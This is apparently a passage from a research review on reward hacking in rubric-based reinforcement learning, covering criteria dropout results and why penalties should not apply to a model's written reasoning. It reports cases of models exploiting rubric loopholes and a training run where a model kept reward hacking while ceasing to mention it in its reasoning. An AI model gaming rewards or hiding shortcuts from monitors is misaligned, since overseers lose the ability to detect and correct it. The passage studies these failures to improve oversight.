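| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

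Dropout mainly helped late in training. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. The peak scores with and without dropout were much closer together, so a developer who regularly checked the model with the gold judge would get much of the benefit by stopping training near the peak. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what mattered.

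Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same tidy summary and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the gold score in both subjects at every model size.

The team also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. MetaRubric's changing weights did better, but they depend on how often a separate grading pass finds that the policy fails. MetaRubric also rewrote the criteria. Giving more weight to a criterion that the judge misapplies may simply increase the reward for exploiting it.

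Both kinds of preparation can be combined with revisions during training. Attacks could remove the obvious loopholes first, and dropout could slow the policy in exploiting the rest, which would give a Dynalize-style search more time to find them. But none of these papers tests the combination, and random dropout can't add a criterion that nobody has written.

### Keeping penalties off the model's reasoning

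Many models write out their reasoning before they respond, and a penalty could apply to either part. The reasoning often reveals that a model is taking a shortcut, but penalising it can teach the model to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes signs of this in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

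The 61% drop makes the improvement look much larger than it was. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. But in a similar run where the evaluator could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

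Penalties should therefore apply to what the model does or tells the user, and the evaluator that sets the reward shouldn't see the reasoning. Dynalize's judge checks only the reply and the conversation before it. Rewards for the reply can still affect the reasoning indirectly. In the story run without penalties, the reward model never scored the reasoning, but the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

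A developer might still want the model that proposes penalties to read the policy's reasoning, because this could reveal exploits sooner. If the resulting penalties apply only to responses, the policy gains nothing by hiding a shortcut that is already penalised. But shortcuts that its reasoning never mentions would take longer to find and penalise, so training could still favour them. The developer could check for this by keeping some of the reasoning for a separate monitor that has no influence on rewards or penalties.
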